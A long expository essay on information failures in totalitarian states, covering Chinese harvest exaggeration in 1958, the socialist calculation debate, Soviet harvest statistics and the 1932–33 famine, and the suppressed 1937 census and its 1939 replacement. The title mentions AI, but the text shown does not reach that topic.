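# Information Failures in Totalitarian States: Famine, Policy Error and the Effect of AI

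## What information failure means and why centralised states are prone to it

In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of Chinese agriculture, told Mao Zedong that the year's grain harvest would be about 425 million tons. Tan knew that local officials exaggerated, and he had already marked their claims down. He assured Mao that the country would have 375 million tons even in the worst case. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million tons, as Fan, Xiong and Zhou note in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016), a study of the famine that followed.

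Every government works from incomplete information, but the problem is especially serious in states that control the press, the economy and the careers of officials. People at the bottom often know the facts, but the ruler doesn't hear them, or hears them in a form that is easy to dismiss. Several of the worst famines of the twentieth century happened in such states. Historians and economists still disagree about how much to blame false information and how much to blame rulers who knew enough and continued their policies anyway.

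A totalitarian state is one in which a single party or leader claims control over politics, the economy, the press and private association, and leaves no independent institutions. In practice, no state has ever controlled everything it wanted to. An information failure occurs when decision-makers act on false or missing information that someone in the system could have corrected or supplied, as when a ministry believes a granary is full but county officials know it is empty. A drought that nobody foresaw is not an information failure, because nobody in the system had the information to pass on.

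In the late 1950s, China had officials who could have corrected false farm figures. Xue Muqiao, at one time the director of the National Bureau of Statistics, advised the heads of the provincial bureaus to report whatever farm figures pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine numbers to themselves in case the central government asked for them later.

The reporting chain is the hierarchy of officials (village, county, province, capital) who pass figures up to the ruler. An independent channel is a source of information outside the control of the officials it helps to judge, such as market prices, a free press or an automatic sensor. A channel's independence is always relative to particular officials. A newspaper that belongs to the central party, for example, might be useless as a check on the party but still be quite a good check on county officials.

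### How a ruler learns about the country

A ruler can find out about conditions in roughly eight ways. The table describes a hypothetical state that has all the control it claims. Real states have had less, to varying degrees.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What total control does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' reports | Output, stocks and deaths, district by district | Leaves it in place as the main source, written by people whose careers depend on the contents |
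| Market prices | Scarcity, often before anyone reports it | Removes it: the state closes markets and fixes prices |
| Press | Local disasters and abuses | Removes it: papers print what the party wants printed |
| Courts | Complaints against officials, with evidence from both sides | Removes it as a check: judges answer to the party |
| Elections | How many people object, and where | Removes it: a vote with one candidate reveals almost nothing |
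| Police | Private opinion, hidden stocks, unrest | Usually enlarges it, though police look for enemies more than for mistakes |
| Inspection tours | What a leader can see in person | Leaves it in place, with the hosts choosing the route |
| Foreigners | Outside estimates and travellers' accounts | Restricts it through visas and guides, and lets the ruler dismiss the rest as hostile |

Totalitarian states lose the information that prices, the press, courts and elections provide, and are left with official reports, the police, inspection tours and a little foreign information. The lost channels let people who owe officials nothing contradict them, while most of the remaining information passes through people with a reason to slant it. The secret police are a partial exception because they report to the top through their own chain of command and can embarrass a provincial governor, but their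 officers also have careers to protect.

Fan and colleagues describe how far this went in China during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for very rapid industrialisation that Mao began in 1958. Officials passed information up level by level, and the central government relied on provincial officials for its figures on grain production, yields and distribution. It also used those figures to grade the officials who sent them. The state had shut the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage, and the official media reported record harvests. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials typically staged what they saw. The statistical service did not help either, because the national bureau had no field offices of its own and the local bureaus obeyed local governments.

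Private organisations distort information too. Fan and colleagues suggest that such distortion may have contributed to the American financial crisis of 2008. They point to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, where the chief executive dismissed two dissenting chief risk managers shortly before the bank went bankrupt. A bank's employees can flatter their chief just as county secretaries do, but a bank also has creditors, competitors and a share price that it doesn't control. A totalitarian state tries to have no such independent checks. Fear protects its ruler but also stops people from telling him the truth, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma.

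### The dispute over planning, 1920–1945

Well before any of these famines, economists were arguing about whether a central authority could know enough to run an economy. The classic dispute ran from 1920 to 1945, though Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) follow the later debates it led to through a full century.

The argument began with Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist and firm opponent of socialism. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he asked how a state that owned all the means of production would decide how to use them. People could still trade consumer goods with one another, using money, so those goods would have prices of a sort. But steel, coal, machines and land would have no market prices, because the state would own them all and nobody would exchange them. Without those prices, planners could not work out what a project cost.

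Mises used the example of a railway. A new line makes some freight cheaper, but it uses up labour, iron, coal, building material and machines. In a market economy, someone converts the benefits and the inputs into money and compares them. Mises's planner knows the quantities in tons and hours but has no common unit for comparing them.

Socialists of the time proposed hours of labour as the missing unit. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make in total. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The first good uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce, but the two goods look the same in accounts kept in labour hours.

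Mises conceded that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people most urgently needed, and that they could do without calculation altogether in an imaginary economy where nothing ever changed. He still concluded that socialism abolishes rational economy, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. An economy can run for a long time with poor calculation, as the Soviet economy did.

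The best-known socialist answer came from Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who used the same market theory as his opponents. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, agreed that planners needed prices and denied that they needed markets in capital goods to get them. (He thanked Mises for raising the matter and proposed a statue of him for the hall of the planning board.) In his scheme consumers buy freely, while a Central Planning Board announces prices for everything that factories use. Managers must treat those prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and produce up to the point where one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board then corrects its prices by trial and error. Lange restated the rule in an essay three decades later: start from any set of prices, raise a price wherever demand exceeds supply, lower it in the opposite case, and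 repeat. In symbols, for each good,

new price = old price + *k* × (demand − supply),

where *k* is a positive number that fixes the size of each step. When every bracket is zero the board has found its equilibrium prices.

Lange's proposal was a clever reply to one specific objection. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had earlier shown that the equilibrium of a socialist economy could be written as a system of simultaneous equations. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins answered that nobody could in practice solve thousands of them. Lange's board doesn't have to, because it raises prices when there is a shortage and lowers them when there is a surplus. Lange later admitted that he had only assumed these adjustments would converge.

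Hayek replied in 1940 that if the aim was to imitate competition, real competition looked better than the imitation, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. He also had a more practical worry, which the Warsaw economist Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in his introduction to the 1990 edition of the essay by Mises. Someone would have to verify the managers' calculations, and Hayek asked what would stop the managers from cheating. *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987) reports that Lange promised an answer for that autumn but didn't produce one for a quarter of a century. When Lange had the chance of a second edition in 1945, he told the publisher that the study was too far from his current view to be worth revising. Kowalik attributes this to Lange's move towards a mixed economy with real markets. Lange's change of mind left the original scheme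 without its ablest defender, though it doesn't refute the scheme.

By then Hayek had moved the dispute from calculation to knowledge. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody holds all the data about an economy, so economists were wrong to treat the problem as one of working out the answer from them. Much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a certain machine stands idle on certain days, that a warehouse has surplus stock, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge can act on it at once, but they can't send it to a ministry as statistics, because statistics combine things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

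Prices get around this difficulty without anyone collecting the knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, they use less, the prices of substitutes change, and the adjustment spreads through thousands of firms, of which perhaps a handful know the cause. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications, with each producer watching a few dials. He didn't think it worked perfectly, but he argued in this essay that it makes fuller use of existing knowledge than central planning does.

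When Lange returned to the argument in the 1960s, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in under a second, "so what's the trouble?" He conceded that some processes would still be too complex for any machine. His reply answers the objection that there are thousands of equations to solve, but not Hayek's later argument, because planners would still have to get the numbers to put into the equations.

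### Honest ignorance and false reports

Hayek's problem remains even when every official is honest. He had insisted on this ten years earlier, in his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), by Pierson, Mises and colleagues. There he asked whether planning would achieve its purpose even if everyone did as they should. He complained that older critics of socialism had asked only whether the authorities could get people to carry out a plan properly, which made the trouble look like a matter of psychology or education. Falsified reports are a different problem, one of incentives, because the official knows the true figure and gains by sending another.

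A national harvest shows the difference between the two problems. The total is one of the simplest facts a government could want to know about its farms, and statistics convey it well. Honest officials would lose many local details as they passed reports upward, such as which grain was damp, which field flooded, or which village could spare its seed, but they would not misstate the total by a factor of two. When a government makes an error that large about something its own clerks can weigh, dispersed knowledge isn't a sufficient explanation, and one has to ask what happened to people who reported low numbers.

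The remedies also differ. When the centre lacks local knowledge, the remedy is to let the person on the spot decide. To reduce lying, the state has to change what officials gain from it or find a source they don't control. Market prices help with both problems because they reflect local knowledge and county secretaries don't set them, so a state that abolishes grain markets loses both benefits.

In actual disasters, slow information and false reporting are hard to separate, and scholars of the Chinese famine disagree about which to emphasise. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared built a model in which a planned economy can't easily collect and respond to new information when output suddenly falls. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, a short Marginal Revolution blog post, recommended their paper as an applied study of Mises and Hayek. That description is fair, because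 in the model slow information can do the damage without any fraud. Fan and colleagues emphasise the officials who inflated their figures to please Mao.

Small lies can compound into a large error as reports move up a hierarchy. Suppose that a village harvests 100 tons of grain and that each of four levels adds 20 per cent before passing the figure on. The village reports 120 tons, the county 144, the province about 173 and the ministry in the capital about 207, so the ruler sees a harvest twice its real size. If he then sets procurement (the compulsory delivery of grain to the state) at a quarter of the reported crop, he takes about 52 tons and believes that the village has kept 155, when it has kept only 48.

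Honest mistakes mostly cancel out when reports are added together, but lies that all err in the same direction do not, however many reports are combined. If 1,000 villages of equal size each misjudge their crop by around 20 per cent, some too high and some too low, and independently of one another, the total is off by well under 1 per cent.

The ruler also cannot easily undo the damage by marking the figure down, as Tan's estimate shows, because that requires knowing the size of the exaggeration. If the ruler receives the figure of 207 and suspects that each level has added between 10 and 30 per cent, the true harvest could be anything from about 73, which would mean famine, to about 142, which would mean plenty. And if officials come to expect a discount, they have a reason to exaggerate more.

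### Three possibilities

Even grossly false reports don't prove that the ruler was deceived, so each historical case needs to be tested for three possibilities. The ruler may not have known the truth. He may have received accurate information but refused to believe it, for example because it contradicted his theory of farming or because he distrusted whoever brought it. Or he may have known and believed it, and accepted the result for the sake of another goal or even wanted it.

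Ignorance, refusal to believe and knowing acceptance are each identified by different evidence. The evidence for ignorance is which reports reached the ruler and when, and whether policy changed once accurate ones arrived. Records of warnings that were delivered and then punished point to refusal to believe. Knowing acceptance is the hardest to establish, because it requires an accurate report, evidence that the ruler took it seriously, and subsequent orders that made things worse.

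Whether better reporting would save lives depends on which one is right. In the first case, it would. In the second, it might save some if the ruler found the new source harder to dismiss. In the third, it would make no difference, or would help him find the hidden grain.

Real cases can fit more than one of the three possibilities. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao did not know the extent of the famine, but they accept that he and other leaders recognised that the yield figures were inflated and that wishful thinking kept them from seeing by how much. That partly fits the second possibility. A ruler may also have caused his own ignorance by closing the markets and punishing the people who brought bad news, in which case ignorance is a poor excuse even if it is real. And a ruler who was ignorant of a famine in the autumn may have had reliable reports by the spring, so ignorance can't explain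 the orders he gave after that.

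## Harvest figures and famine in the Soviet Union, 1928–1933

In January 1928 Soviet officials began taking grain from the peasants by force, because the peasants would not sell it at the price the state offered. Joseph Stalin, who by then dominated the Communist Party, wanted to build heavy industry rapidly and needed grain to feed the growing towns and to export in exchange for machinery. The state collected 11 million tons after the 1927 harvest and 16 million after the smaller 1929 harvest, according to *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2004), a history of the famine years that draws on the Soviet archives.

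In late 1929 the party moved on to collectivisation, the forced merger of some 25 million peasant farms into about a quarter of a million collective farms. The political police, the OGPU, arrested or exiled peasants as "kulaks", which in theory meant rich peasants. In the first nine months of 1930 it arrested 283,717 people in the category punished most harshly, and itself classified fewer than half of them as kulaks. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households belonged to collective farms.

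Each year the planners estimated the harvest and set a procurement quota, and the villages used the rest for food, seed and animal feed. Any overestimate came out of the villages' share. In October 1931 officials put the harvest at 78 million tons and planned to collect 24 million, which seemed to leave the countryside with about 54 million. Davies and Wheatcroft think the real harvest was between 57 and 65 million tons, which would have left the countryside with 34 to 42 million after the state took its grain.

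### Counting the harvest

Statisticians can measure a harvest by weighing the grain that reaches the barn after threshing, or by estimating the ripe crop while it stands in the field. This estimate, known as the biological yield, is always higher, because grain spills, rots and disappears on the way to the barn. In the Soviet Union, the barn harvest was normally 20 to 30 per cent lower than the biological yield.

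In the 1920s, Soviet statisticians estimated the harvest from samples and the reports of voluntary correspondents, then added a correction because peasants everywhere tend to understate their crops to lower their taxes. The size of the correction was a matter of judgement. Gosplan, the state planning agency, argued for a large one, and the Central Statistical Administration opposed it without success.

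Independent statisticians lost the dispute over harvest figures for good in 1929. That August the official estimate for the year was 76.5 million tons, nearly 6 per cent above 1928, and economists outside the party still felt able to dispute it privately. In September Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest associates, publicly condemned the influence of rival socialist parties on grain statistics. In October the authorities stripped the leading sceptic, Vladimir Groman, of all influence. They later cut the estimate to 71.7 million tons, 2 per cent below 1928.

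The state also changed who did the reporting. In Siberia, representatives of the village councils replaced the voluntary correspondents in 1930 (Il’inykh, 2022, *Организация урожайной статистики зерновых культур в Сибири в 1930-е годы*). They had to report biological yield as well as the results of threshing.

Officials came to announce a very high harvest figure each year during grain collection, to justify the quota, and to lower it afterwards so that the next year's harvest would not look bad by comparison. Even the lowered figure was too high. The table gives the harvests in millions of tons. The last column compares the final official figure with the range that Davies and Wheatcroft consider plausible.

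| Harvest | Official estimate during the season | Final official figure in the 1930s | Davies and Wheatcroft | Official excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | — | 73.3 | 63–70 | 5–16% |
| 1929 | 76.5 | 71.7 | 62–69 | 4–16% |
| 1930 | 88 | 83.5 | 73–77 | 8–14% |
| 1931 | 78 | 69.5 | 57–65 | 7–22% |
| 1932 | 76–78 | 69.9 | 55–60 | 16–27% |
| 1933 | 100 | 89.8 | 70–77 | 17–28% |

The historian Mark Tauger puts the 1932 harvest lower still, at about 50 million tons, on the basis of the collective farms' annual reports. Davies and Wheatcroft answer that farms in low-yield regions were over-represented in those reports. The reports covered 87 per cent of farms in the North Caucasus, where yields were very low, but 22 per cent around Moscow, where yields were more than twice as high. Reweighting the regions brings the total to 55–57 million tons. Soviet statisticians secretly reached a similar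 figure. They could reconcile the official harvest with the known uses of grain only by subtracting losses and an item called *nevyazka* ("not tied in"), and their lowest result for 1932 was 56.8 million tons. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) uses Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940 as a test case for a mathematical model of a misinformed ruler.

Biological yield became the basis of the national figure only with the 1933 harvest, so it cannot explain the overestimates that preceded the famine. A new state commission ran 10,421 observation points, where volunteers laid a frame one metre square over the ripe crop, cut the ears inside it and weighed the grain to estimate the yield per hectare. The commission then deducted about 10 per cent for unavoidable losses, although actual losses were usually two or three times as high. Its final figure was 89.8 million tons, while the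 collective farms' reports implied about 68 million.

Foreign observers doubted the official harvest figures. In *Russia's Harvest in 1933*, the *Observer*'s Moscow correspondent described the amazement abroad that a record crop could directly follow widespread hunger. *Russia's Harvest*, a *Manchester Guardian* report, noted that unofficial Soviet and foreign estimates for 1932 tended to be much lower than the official one. Wheatcroft (1981) recounts that Western specialists rejected the claimed surge in output at the time, and that Soviet authorities eventually accepted that biological yield had distorted the figures. After Stalin's death, Soviet statisticians cut the 1933 figure to 68.4 million tons but left the 1932 figure unchanged, which wrongly made the 1932 famine harvest appear larger than the harvest that ended the famine.

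### From the plan of 1931 to the famine of 1933

The weather in 1930 was unusually good, and the leadership took the resulting harvest as a sign that collectivisation worked. The first plan for 1931 was based on a harvest of almost 99 million tons. There was a drought that year, but the state still collected 22.8 million tons, which was more than in 1930 and between 35 and 40 per cent of the crop. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports that news of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement. Peasants with too little to eat ate their seed grain, which damaged the next crop.

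People in Kazakhstan were already starving. Many Kazakhs lived off their herds, and the drive to bring livestock under state control destroyed those herds. The number of cattle in the region fell from 7.7 million in 1928 to 1.7 million in 1933. Davies and Wheatcroft estimate that hunger killed 1.3 to 1.5 million people there, with deaths starting a year earlier than in the grain regions.

In Ukraine registered rural deaths rose above normal in April 1932 and stayed high until August. The leaders retreated a little that spring. In January they had planned to collect 29.5 million tons from the coming harvest, and by July they had cut the plan to 23.3 million. But they still expected a crop of more than 75 million tons, and the crop failed again. A hot spell in early June and the heavy rain after it contributed to the failure, as did exhausted soil, careless work by demoralised peasants, and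 a shortage of animals to pull the ploughs. Horses, oxen and tractors together supplied almost a quarter less power than in 1928.

How much the weather was to blame is disputed. *Stalin's Famine*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, summarises work by the economist Natalya Naumenko in which weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest. In her data, more collectivised Ukrainian districts had higher mortality in 1933 than less collectivised ones with similar land, past productivity and weather.

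From August 1932 Moscow combined concessions with terror. A law of 7 August imposed death, or ten years' imprisonment in mitigating circumstances, for stealing collective-farm grain. Between August and January the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, cut the collection plan in stages by about 4 million tons. Meanwhile Stalin sent Molotov and another close deputy, Lazar Kaganovich, to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to extract what remained of the quota. To punish villages that fell short, officials seized other food, cut off supplies of goods and deported peasants. In the end the state collected 18.5 million tons of grain.

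The Soviet Union exported about 1.6 million tons of grain in the 1932/33 farming year. That would have fed some 5.6 million people for a year at 0.778 kilograms per person per day, a Soviet standard that Markevich and colleagues use. The Politburo cut exports from 613,000 tons in the first half of 1932 to 223,000 tons in the first half of 1933, but didn't stop them.

Hungry peasants tried to leave their villages, and on 22 January 1933 Stalin and Molotov ordered the authorities to prevent mass departures from Ukraine and the North Caucasus. By mid-March the OGPU had arrested 220,000 people and sent 187,000 of them back to their villages. The registered rural death rate eventually reached thirteen times its normal level in Ukraine, nine times in the Lower Volga region and nearly seven times in the North Caucasus. Moscow released about 330,000 tons of grain as food for the countryside, of which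 194,000 tons went to Ukraine.

The press could not mention any of this. In February Stalin complained that American correspondents had "cooked up calumnies" about the North Caucasus, and the Politburo ruled that foreign journalists needed police permission to travel. In the famines of 1891 and 1921, publicity had brought food from abroad. Davies and Wheatcroft think that by the end of 1932 only an appeal for foreign grain could have given the country a chance of avoiding famine. They think the Politburo never considered one because it would have meant admitting failure.

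### How many people died

Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union range from about 5 million to 10.8 million. Markevich and colleagues list 5.5 to 6.5 million from Davies and Wheatcroft, 5 to 7 million from the Russian historian Viktor Kondrashin, 7 million from the British historian Robert Conquest, and 7.2 to 10.8 million from Russian historical demographers. They also cite demographic studies that put deaths in Ukraine alone at 2.6 million and 3.9 million. Ukrainian politicians have claimed 7 to 10 million deaths there, which Davies and Wheatcroft call greatly exaggerated.

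Registered excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected at the death rate of normal years, come to 2.9 million for 1932 and 1933. Adding excess deaths in Kazakhstan, which had no registration system, and in police-run camps and settlements brings the total to about 4.6 million. But some villages stopped registering deaths. When demographers took the 1926 population, added registered births and subtracted registered deaths, they got 6 million more people than the 1937 census counted.

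The total depends largely on how many of those missing millions are attributed to the famine. One group of Russian demographers attributed most of the unexplained deaths to it and reached 8.5 million. Davies and Wheatcroft argue that officials had under-recorded infant deaths, and deaths in the non-European republics, throughout the period between the censuses. They therefore attribute only about 1.1 million of the unexplained deaths to the famine, for a total of 5.7 million. They call their correction a guesstimate and say that different assumptions could raise or lower it.

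### What Stalin knew

Ignorance partly explains the targets. Those for 1931 and the first ones for 1932 were based on harvest forecasts that the leaders seem to have believed, and the leaders cut the targets when the forecasts fell. But they had contributed to their own ignorance by driving out the people who argued for lower numbers.

Information failure explains much less from the summer of 1932 onward. On 18 June Stalin wrote to the Politburo that some Ukrainian districts were in a state of "ruin and famine". He blamed the way officials had organised the collections. In September two central agencies cut their harvest estimates to between 67 and 71 million tons, while officials were still collecting grain. Local reporting had gaps. According to a police report, one doctor said that he and his colleagues didn't write memoranda about starvation because they feared being accused of sabotage.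 But at the height of the famine the political police described it in great detail, and summaries of their reports went to Moscow. Davies and Wheatcroft conclude that Stalin was "fully informed" about the famine's scale.

The estimate of July 1932 put the harvest at 76 to 78 million tons, but the true crop was probably 55 to 60 million. A leader who believed the estimate would have been looking for 16 to 23 million tons of grain that didn't exist, roughly as much as the state collected that year. He would have had to conclude that peasants throughout the countryside were stealing and hiding it.

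More reports of shortage could not easily change Stalin's mind. An honest farm chairman with no grain and a dishonest one with plenty would both report a shortage, so a suspicious reader could not tell from the report alone whether it was true. If many officials said the same thing, they looked like a conspiracy. In August 1932 Stalin told Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas. Their opposition was a fairly good measure of how bad things were, but Stalin concluded that the government "could lose Ukraine". In December the Politburo accused Ukrainian nationalists inside the party and the local bureaucracy of sabotaging procurement.

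Soviet officials treated even hunger as suspect. The order of January 1933 against peasant movement blamed the exodus on enemies of Soviet power and Polish agents, and put the word "peasants" in inverted commas. In May, when people were dying in enormous numbers, Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. Lower officials reasoned the same way. A Ukrainian party report of 28 February claimed that most of the hungry were lazy people who disrupted the collective farms, but officials in the Dnepropetrovsk region reported the same day that many of the hungry had worked well above the average number of days.

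The suspicion had some basis, because peasants did understate crops and take grain from the fields. The police arrested 35,711 people for stealing grain from the 1933 harvest. In the North Caucasus, many of the thieves were women, children and men unable to work, from households with no crop of their own. They stole because they were hungry, and the arrests then confirmed that grain was disappearing.

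The same suspicion shaped the statistics for 1933. That June, on the second day of a conference about measuring the new harvest, *Pravda* printed on its front page a telegram from Molotov and Stalin to the leaders of the Odessa region. They accused managers of the region's state grain farms of deliberately lowering their estimates, and demanded that the guilty be expelled and prosecuted as "thieves and plunderers of state property". Within days the region's leaders had dismissed the director and his deputies. Local forecasts across the country suddenly rose by 20 to 30 per cent. Valerian Osinsky, who chaired the harvest commission, wanted to wait until a month after threshing to set the final figure, but his colleagues outvoted him three to one.

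### Deliberate famine, policy error or bias against Ukrainians

Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) and Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) are the best-known arguments that the government intentionally used famine as a weapon against Ukraine. Ukrainians were the largest ethnic group in the grain-surplus regions, they resisted collectivisation especially hard, and Stalin openly feared losing the republic. The sealed borders, the purge of alleged nationalists and the refusal to seek help abroad are also consistent with this view. However, no order to starve Ukraine has been found, and people also starved on the Volga and in Kazakhstan. Conquest later qualified his position, telling Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that he did not think Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine, but that Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent and put other Soviet interests first.

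Davies and Wheatcroft see the Soviet leaders as "desperate and brutal men trying to cope with a crisis" that their own policies had partly caused. They point out that the state repeatedly cut quotas and sent grain back to the villages, and that the crisis damaged Stalin's own programme by forcing him to cut defence plans and machinery imports. They still hold him responsible, arguing that there was not enough grain and he chose to feed the towns. Their view is fairly close to Conquest's revised view. The economist Michael Ellman differs more from them, attributing some of the deaths to drought and misguided policy, and others to a deliberate policy of starvation in 1932–33.

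Markevich and colleagues assembled yearly data on deaths, population, weather, production and procurement for nineteen provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which held 84 per cent of the Soviet population in 1926. The official harvest figures were unreliable, so they calculated harvests from procurement. The state had counted the grain it procured, and a classified Gosplan report gave procurement as a share of production. Dividing the amount procured by that share gives the harvest. As a check, they also predicted harvests from weather and geography, which officials could not falsify.

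By their calculation, Ukraine grew 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932 and the state took 4.2 million, which left rural Ukrainians half a kilogram each per day, below the standard of 0.778 kilograms. Without procurement, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. If the crop had been shared among everyone in Ukraine, including people in towns, each person would have had 0.79 kilograms. The last figure appears to contradict the claim that there was too little grain to go round, but it is barely above the standard, and seed for the next year also had to come out of it. However, the standard covers the needs of working people, and people can survive on less.

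Their main test is a regression, which in simplified form reads

deaths per 1,000 next year = *β* × (Ukrainian share × famine year) + *γ* × (grain per head × famine year) + controls.

The controls account for lasting differences between provinces, changes that affected all provinces in the same year, and the effect of urbanisation. If poor harvests caused the deaths, provinces with more grain should have lost fewer people, making *γ* negative. The estimate of *γ* was not negative, and *β* was large and positive. The model predicts 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians but the same weather and urbanisation. According to the paper, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower across the three republics.

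The pattern also held in Russia and Belarus, where a quarter of the Ukrainians in the sample lived, and across districts within the same province. Other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. Mortality dropped abruptly at the border between Ukraine and Russia, but the drop disappeared after adjusting for how many Ukrainians lived in each district.

Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so these findings rest on comparisons between places, and the 92 per cent figure assumes that the estimated relationship is accurate. The study also leaves out Kazakhstan because reliable data were lacking. Bias in who received food does not by itself establish a plan to kill. The study attributes about half of the effect to procurement and suggests the wish to control agriculture as a possible motive.

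Markevich and colleagues found the same pattern in the procurement targets that the state published in 1928. Even by the planners' own production figures, those targets left Ukrainian areas a smaller share of their grain than other areas. This suggests that the pattern did not arise only because planners overestimated Ukrainian harvests more than others and set quotas to match.

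## The suppressed census, Lysenko and the warnings of 1941

The famine of 1931–33 left the Soviet Union with millions fewer people than its leaders claimed, and the next national census was bound to show this. The government had planned the census for December 1933 but postponed it repeatedly and finally held it on 6 January 1937.

### The census of 1937

Stalin told a party congress in January 1934 that the population had reached 168 million. Tolts (2001) reports in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* that the statisticians' internal estimate for the same date was 160.5 million, which implied that the population had fallen during 1933. In 1935 Stalin claimed that the country was gaining about 3 million people a year. Three years of growth at that rate would have brought his 168 million to about 177 million by the time of the census.

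It isn't clear whether Stalin made up the figure of 168 million. Mikhail Kurman, a population statistician, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin added about 8 million on his own initiative and told the head of the statistical office that he himself knew which figure to give. *A Note on Demographic Data as an Indicator of the Tragedy* (Wheatcroft, 2000) instead traces the figure to an estimate that Ivan Kraval, a senior official in the office, had supplied to a planning commission. Kurman's account implies that Stalin knew he was misleading the congress, while Wheatcroft's implies that Stalin's own statisticians had misled him. The internal estimate proves that someone in the office had a much better number, but not that Stalin had seen it.

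Stalin edited the census form himself. He cut the questions from eighteen to fourteen and added one about religion, according to *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* (Corley, 1994). He chose Orthodox Christmas Eve as the census date.

Kraval, who by then headed the office, sent the preliminary result to Stalin and Molotov on 11 February. The total was 162,003,225, about 8 million below the running estimate the office had given them. In his *Report on the Census* (1937), Kraval blamed the shortfall on the registration of births and deaths, which he called exceptionally badly organised, and noted that the population was still growing faster than England's or Germany's. He also listed the farming regions with "unfavourable" figures, among them most of rural Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the lands along the Volga. He commented that kulaks had resisted collectivisation most fiercely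 in these regions. In the Dnepropetrovsk region the rural population had fallen by 26.3 per cent since 1926.

Kurman tried to account for the missing 8 million people. He attributed 2 million to Kazakhs who had left for China, 1 million to unregistered deaths in 1933, and 1 to 1.5 million to unregistered deaths in other years. Another 1 to 1.5 million were unregistered people held by the NKVD, the successor to the OGPU. He attributed the remaining 2.5 million to errors in the censuses of 1926 and 1937.

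The answers about religion were also unwelcome in an atheist state. On census day *Pravda* predicted that the number of believers would be "very insignificant". But 55.3 million people, 56 per cent of those aged sixteen and over, told census takers that they believed in God or followed a religion.

The police arrested Kurman and three other senior census staff in March. The government removed Kraval in the spring and annulled the census on 25 September, citing violations of statistical science. Statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War* dates Kraval's execution to 26 September, the day *Pravda* published the decision. His successor, Ivan Vermenichev, helped purge the office until the police arrested him in December. By Tolts's count, the state executed three successive heads of Soviet statistics in these years.

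Historians disagree about why Kraval was shot. Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, considers the count exceptionally thorough and thinks the government suppressed it largely because it exposed the famine deaths. Volkov (1997), in *Как стало кривым зеркало общества* ("How society's mirror became distorted"), likewise argues that the organisers suffered because their results were accurate. Wheatcroft thinks Kraval's main offence was the earlier estimate, which had led Stalin and Molotov to quote inflated figures in public. On his account, statisticians could report bad news fairly safely in secret, but misinforming the leadership was dangerous. Kurman's case gives this view some support, because he argued in his defence that he had tried to warn Kraval, and he was sent to a camp rather than shot. But a provincial statistician who saw that the people who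 reported 162 million were in prison could hardly have drawn such a fine distinction.

Later demographers have largely vindicated the count. They correct it upward by only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, to 162.7 or 162.8 million.

### The replacement count of 1939

Ivan Sautin, who ran the next census, was a teacher of political economy with no apparent training in statistics. His staff counted the population on 17 January 1939, without the question on religion. In February he reported a preliminary total of 167.3 million. On 10 March Stalin told the party congress that the country had 170 million people, and the official result was 170.6 million.

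Volkov put the number of people actually counted at 167.6 million. Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, describes how officials reached the higher figure of 170.6 million. They added people from "control forms", which were meant to check whether enumerators had missed anyone, and then raised the total by 1 per cent for a supposed undercount. Dividing 170.6 million by 1.01 gives about 168.9 million, so the control forms added roughly 1.3 million people and the 1 per cent increase another 1.7 million.

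Officials also reassigned the census forms of 758,743 prisoners in Russian labour camps to Ukraine and Kazakhstan, where the famine had left the largest gaps in the population. These prisoners made up 1.2 per cent of Ukraine's official population and 6.1 per cent of Kazakhstan's. The reassignment also hid the number of prisoners in the camp regions.

Even the figure of 167.6 million may be too high. Under the instructions, enumerators had to count everyone who had slept in a building, and also its residents who had spent the night elsewhere in the same town. Someone who stayed overnight with a cousin across town could therefore appear on two forms. Tolts says he doesn't know how often this happened. Sergei Maksudov is more favourable to the census. He argues in *Некоторые проблемы оценки потерь населения в годы коллективизации* ("Some problems in estimating population losses in the years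 of collectivisation") that hundreds of thousands of enumerators did careful work. His estimate is 168.6 million, so he too thinks the published total was inflated.

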